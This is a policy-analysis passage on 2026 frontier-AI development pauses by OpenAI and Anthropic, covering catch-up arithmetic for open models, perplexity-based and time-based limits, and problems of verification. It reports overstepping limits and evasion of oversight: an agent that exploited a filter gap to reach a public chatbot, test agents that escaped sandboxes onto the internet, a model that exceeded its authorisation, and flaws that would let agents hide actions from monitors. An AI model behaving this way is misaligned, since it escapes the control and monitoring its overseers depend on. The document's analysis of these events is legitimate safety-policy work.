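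OpenAI's August pauses followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and an alarming result from Astra, then an unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI was partly keeping an earlier promise, since its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development, as well as at release, for any model that reached the critical level.

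OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring a model now takes about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors. But OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), 27 days after its warning. The pause changed the conditions under which OpenAI built and sold the model, but it didn't delay the release for long.

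The September pause was broader, though a smaller incident caused it. An agent meant to look up information found a gap in the network filters and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI permanently ended that training run. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its closed environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI made repairs and restarted training 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

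OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Cancelling a release means giving up sales, so it costs more than a short pause. But the shelved model still exists, and the company can learn from it when training the next one.

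These decisions show that a lab can stop, at least briefly. They are weaker evidence that a lab would stop for other people's sake, because a company whose agents have broken into its own systems has selfish reasons to fix the problem. OpenAI's two training pauses also totaled only 25 days.

Anthropic's delay is a better test because no incident forced it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January.

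Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay. So Anthropic held back while a rival moved ahead quickly, which Kaplan had said in February would help nobody. Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so it had the money to wait. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was voluntary, since big training runs also start late for ordinary reasons, such as chips that haven't arrived.

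### The arithmetic of a lone pause

Anthropic's June report made Kaplan's point less bluntly. According to Fudan University's summary, a pause by a single lab would accomplish much less than a joint one, because the lab would fall behind without making the world much safer. The difference depends on who is following that lab and how closely.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If every closed lab stopped for six months and open developers continued at their usual speed, the open models would catch up after about four months and be about two months ahead by the end of the pause.

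But open developers may slow down during a pause, because many of them learn from the closed labs by copying published methods or training on closed models' answers. The table shows where the closed labs would stand after a pause, depending on how fast the open developers moved without new closed models to learn from.

| Length of pause | Open developers at full speed | At two-thirds speed | At half speed |
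|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 2.6 months ahead | 3.1 months ahead | 3.3 months ahead |
| 4 months | Level | 1.3 months ahead | 2 months ahead |
| 6 months | 2 months behind | Level | 1 month ahead |
| 12 months | 8 months behind | 4 months behind | 2 months behind |

The closed labs' lead over open developers also limits how long a pause by those labs can delay the first dangerous model. Suppose the closed labs would build such a model in 12 months and the open developers, at full speed, in 16. A two-month pause would delay the first dangerous model to month 14. A six-month pause would delay the closed labs' model to month 18, but the open developers would still finish theirs in month 16. Any pause longer than four months would therefore delay the first dangerous model by only four months. That model would also be available for anyone to download, and nobody could recall it.

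A single company has even less room to slow down. Amodei says that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up almost half of Anthropic's lead. If the rival is level, the delay doesn't postpone the first dangerous model, although it may make Anthropic's own model safer and encourage others to wait.

Kaplan was therefore too pessimistic about a lab with a clear lead and roughly right about a lab without one. This is a decent argument for the condition Anthropic added in February. But if every lab adopted the condition, labs in a close race would never pause, even though they are the most tempted to cut corners. Each lab would also decide for itself whether it had a clear lead.

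Estimates of the American lead differ. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, Amodei puts American labs no more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate of four months, unless the two measure different things. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates, and that fear of China is not such a strong objection to a pause. With a 12-month lead, American labs could stop for six months and still be six months ahead. They would also restart with far more chips than most of their pursuers, so they might regain the lead if they lost it for a few weeks.

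### Limits that cover everyone

If the leading developers pause for longer than it would take others to catch up, the pause has to include those others too. This is easier to arrange than it would be for most software, because only a few companies can train frontier models, and they need huge numbers of advanced chips, most of which are made by one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. The data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they are about as hard to hide as a uranium enrichment plant.

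An agreement also has to define the limit. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to always choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If those are natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to below about 2.2.

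Pachocki likes perplexity as a measure because new abilities tend to appear as it falls. But he admits that labs test on different texts, and that letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* explains. A lab could therefore obey a perplexity limit and still build a much more dangerous model. Pachocki did not set an initial limit, and he left open who would check compliance, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

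Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, to be loosened as safety improves. The company wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control, a promise that makes sense only if it is possible not to build it.

Amodei's speed limit is based on time rather than ability. He wants a law that makes labs wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It hardly affects today's research but would slow a runaway process a great deal, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose a lab needs 180 days to build its next model with the old model's help, and 120 with the new one's. If it has to use the old model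 for the first 90 days, it does half the work in that time and the rest in 60 days, so it finishes 30 days late. A 14-day wait delays it by less than five days. If the new model could instead do the whole job in 18 days, the 90-day wait would stretch that to 99 days, and even the 14-day wait would stretch it to about 31.

Checking compliance may be the hardest part of stopping development. OpenAI restarted its training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October, so for three weeks most outsiders couldn't have known that the pause was over. The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits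 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that the labs have not given embedded evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have even more trouble in a Chinese lab that had not invited them.

Politics is a further obstacle. In September the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Three days later, Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed obstacles including the profit motive, competition at home and abroad, and President Trump's opposition. The companies also disagree about open models, which would cause a pause by closed labs alone to fail. In July nearly every major technology company, including OpenAI but not Anthropic, signed a letter asking the government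 to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large labs to write rules that keep newcomers out. The worry about officials is reasonable, and courts and elections only partly address it. The worry about newcomers is weaker, since Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

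Governments are not uniformly hostile, either. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that by August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not limit development, but it could precede agreements that do. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, decades before they let inspectors count each other's missiles.

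Limits on AI may not last for decades. Making fuel for nuclear bombs is still difficult 80 years after the first bomb, whereas training a model of a given ability gets cheaper as methods improve. If the cost halves every year, a model that costs $1 billion to train now will cost about $31 million in five years and $1 million in ten. Inspectors in a few dozen data centres might be able to enforce a limit for the first few years. By the tenth year, governments would need either to monitor thousands of companies and universities or to have used the time to learn how to make such models safe.
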